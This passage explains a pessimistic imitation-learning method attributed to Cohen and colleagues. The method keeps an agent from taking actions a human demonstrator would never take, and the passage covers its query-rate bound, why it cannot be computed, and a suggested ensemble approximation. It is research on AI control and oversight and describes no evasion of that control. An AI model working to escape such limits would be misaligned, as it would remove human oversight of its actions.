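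If the truth is among the leading hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the driver does, so it again gives probability zero to anything the driver would never do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the driver, so limiting the first also limits the second.

The agent asks for help less and less often. The proof shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. That still allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which gives about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

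The exact method can't be computed in practice, and no known tractable version keeps the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The method may also limit an agent that could outperform people, because it rules out good actions that people would never take as well as bad ones.
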